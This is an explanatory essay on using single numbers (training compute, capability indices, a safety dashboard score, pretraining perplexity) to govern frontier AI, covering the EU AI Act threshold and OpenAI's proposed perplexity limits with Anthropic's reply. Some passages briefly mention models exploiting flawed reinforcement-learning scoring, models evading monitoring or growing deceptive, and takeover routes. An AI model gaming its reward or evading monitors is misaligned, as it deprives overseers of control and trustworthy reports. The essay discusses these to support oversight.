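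These are exceptions, and separate thresholds can miss a dangerous combination of abilities. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores 80 in planning, persuasion or cyber skill. System A from the earlier example scores 70 in all three, so it reaches no threshold, but it can complete the takeover route that requires 60 in each. Lowering every threshold to 60 would catch A but still flag system B, whose cyber skill of 80 is not enough for that route. The company would need another threshold for the combination.

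### Training compute in law

The European Union's AI Act uses one number to help decide which developers have the heaviest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common rough estimate for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text.

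Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A developer can calculate this before training starts, without anyone having to agree on a test of intelligence. A developer whose model is above the threshold can still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

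Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. The Code of Practice prioritises four risks: weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also has a longer list of capabilities, and Prandi and colleagues found that developers' standard benchmarks barely test several of them. European rules therefore use compute mainly to select models for scrutiny, then judge those models on more specific evidence.

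Compute is an imperfect guide even for selection. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on frontier AI largely assume that progress comes from larger runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At the time, pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits and companies were turning to reasoning models. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) points to new OpenAI data showing that pretraining is still improving. But Caputo's concern about relying on scale has become more pressing, because developers now get more from each unit of compute.

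Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, these included models that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If McCandlish's figure covers all stages of training, most of those Claude models fall outside the definition. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, but McCandlish's statement doesn't show how many of the models exceed it.

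### How fast an index is rising

Anthropic uses a general capability index to check whether AI progress is accelerating. It introduced the index in its safety-policy evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. The company adapted Epoch AI's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

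Anthropic reported that its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend. At the old rate, gaining 5.8 points would take around five months. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis, raises the question of whether the extra gain was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. This result doesn't settle the question, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so didn't advance the frontier.

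A faster rise in scores also doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best public index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat the behaviour that scores well. New training methods can therefore speed up growth in scores even if AI is doing little of the research.

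Evaluators need evidence about how AI research is done to tell whether AI is speeding it up. METR had access to some of this evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion about AI's contribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

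A rate is a natural measure for this threshold because the threshold concerns the pace of research. Anthropic's policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on expected acceleration. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about how fast persuasion or deception is improving.

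### Combining safety with capability

The dashboard that Emmerson and colleagues published in September 2026 goes further and offers a single rating for systemic risk. Its formula, given earlier, rates safer models higher, using the safety score, s, the Artificial Analysis index score, c, and a weight, w, that the user chooses:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

Among the larger Claude and smaller Mistral systems tested, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average safety score, at 87.9, and Mistral Small 4 had the lowest, at 44.8. The capability scores used for them in this test, 60 and 15, are invented.

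| Weight on capability | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 44.8 |
| 0.5 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| 1 | 40 | 85 |

The order reverses at a weight of about 0.47. Either order could be reasonable, since a weak model that behaves badly may do less harm than a strong one that occasionally behaves badly. The data don't determine which weight is right, so two users can reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

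The formula also handles extreme cases oddly. With w = 0.5, a model that always behaves badly but can do nothing gets √(0 × 100) = 0, the worst possible rating, although it is harmless. A perfectly behaved model with a capability score of 100 also gets 0. Lacking either the ability or the disposition to cause harm should be enough to prevent it, but the geometric mean gives a good rating only when a model both behaves well and has low capability. That may be a sensible precaution when neither measurement is reliable, but the result is not an estimate of risk.

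Averaging hides differences before capability enters the formula. In one view of the dashboard, xAI's models score 59.6 overall and those of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, score 59.3. xAI scores higher on cyber offence (71.2 to 61.1), but Z.ai scores higher on harmful manipulation (48.1 to 41.4). The overall score therefore ranks the two developers in the wrong order for someone concerned about manipulation.

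Emmerson and colleagues say the dashboard is for inspecting evidence, not for certifying models as safe, and users can open each rating to see the benchmarks behind it. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood whether a higher or lower score was better, but only 10 said they understood what the score did not represent. The sample is small, but it suggests that people could easily read more into such a rating than its makers intend.

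### What perplexity measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to their models' progress. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a single number that measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and N the number of tokens. Then

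loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that come next, its loss is ln(64)/3, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Better prediction also allows better compression, because a token takes fewer bits to store if the model expected it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, perplexity measures something closer to the source of AI's abilities than any particular benchmark does. Perplexity also takes longer to reach its limit than a benchmark whose questions become too easy.

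To support the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of its main models for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. As loss fell, the models gained new abilities, starting with fluent conversation and later including expert-level cybersecurity and results on open problems in mathematics.

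Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The loss was measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase, so it most directly measures how well the models predict code. Other text could show a different trend.

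### The proposed limits

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. They would also agree on ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims. Stanciuc notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

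Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, made a broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

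Perplexity is an awkward measure of how far AI exceeds people. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next token better than people did. A limit on perplexity could still slow progress, but perplexity doesn't show how a model compares with people at planning, persuasion or research.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Scores are hard to compare across laboratories, they don't correspond to particular abilities that anyone can act on, and they leave out advances made after pretraining. Nobody knows how much further loss can fall, either, because some text, such as the result of a coin toss, is unpredictable even for a perfect model.

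Comparing scores is difficult partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, with a total loss of 250. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1 and 1.25. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and testing every model on the same passages would remove differences caused by the choice of text. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could organise this fairly easily.

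The same problem may affect OpenAI's graph. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for a change in tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord also worried that its shape might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text.

### Kaplan's reply

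Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measurements and calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

One reason is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

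| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

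Anthropic built the index largely from private benchmarks, so outsiders can't check the exact size of these gaps. But other evidence points the same way. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The AGI Score more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a span that covers much of the same period.

Pretraining is still an important source of progress. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, without the reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from November 2026 also had a much lower loss and was clearly more capable. A limit on loss would therefore block progress from pretraining but not from reinforcement learning.

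Kaplan also argues that developers could evade the limit with little effort. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes the concern that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter "Z". It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite.

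A less obvious trick would be to mix the model's predictions equally with random guesses over all possible tokens. This roughly halves the probability of each correct token that the model expected, which raises the loss by at most ln 2, or 0.69. That maximum is more than three times the whole improvement since GPT-3.5, yet the model still ranks tokens in the same order. An auditor who could inspect the model would probably spot this and reverse it.

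Some cases would be harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company might have a legitimate reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it divides text. Auditors might have to read the training code and data, and do extra training to see whether the model had hidden abilities.

Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A model trained this way can learn to exploit mistakes in how a task is scored instead of doing what its developers wanted. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The added risk is plausible, but its size depends on how much companies would have spent on reinforcement learning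 without the limit, and they already have strong reasons to use it.

### Would an incomplete limit still help?

Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism and still favour the proposal. They think further reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit. But they argue that a limit that misses one source of progress is incomplete rather than harmful, unless it prevents companies from adopting something better.

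Larsen and colleagues are more worried about progress that companies discover but don't use. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, and a company that broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could apply them all at once. Someone could also steal the methods. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too. Lorica (2026) mentions the same problem in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* and suggests watching how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

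Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a general capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent auditors inside the laboratories would check the results. These measures could support a separate proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

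The index would fix the problem with o3 because it includes gains from reinforcement learning. It would still let a strength in one area offset a weakness in another, so a model could stay under the index's limit while becoming much better at deception. Kaplan's separate test of evading monitoring is therefore especially valuable, since it measures an ability that a misaligned model may need, whatever the model's overall score.

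### Whom to regulate, when to test and what to release

Much of the disagreement about single numbers becomes easier to resolve once we ask what decision each number is for.

A regulator deciding which developers need closer scrutiny has to cover many models with little work on each one. It can tolerate some mistakes, because a wrongly selected developer faces only extra tests and paperwork, and the regulator can add a developer that the rule missed. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before they train a model. The compute threshold needs regular revision as training becomes more efficient, and the regulator needs a way to designate capable models that used little compute. Perplexity is less convenient because it can't be measured until the model is trained and a test text is agreed on.

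Perplexity and a capability index can both help developers decide when to repeat dangerous-capability evaluations. A sudden fall in loss gives an early warning because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. The index can then detect capability gains from reinforcement learning. Under the earlier rule of repeating tests after a five-point rise in the index, o1 and o3 would each have triggered a new round. Their loss barely changed, so it would not have prompted new tests. A false alarm leads to another set of tests, and regular testing can find some dangerous capabilities that both measures miss.

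A decision about release needs different evidence, because the evaluator has to rule out every known route to harm. Loss can't rule them out if, as Kaplan says, it gives only a lower bound on capability, and a model with a low index score can still have a dangerous strength. If the model has all the abilities needed for one of those routes, the developer has to rely on evidence about its disposition and safeguards, which neither loss nor an index score measures.
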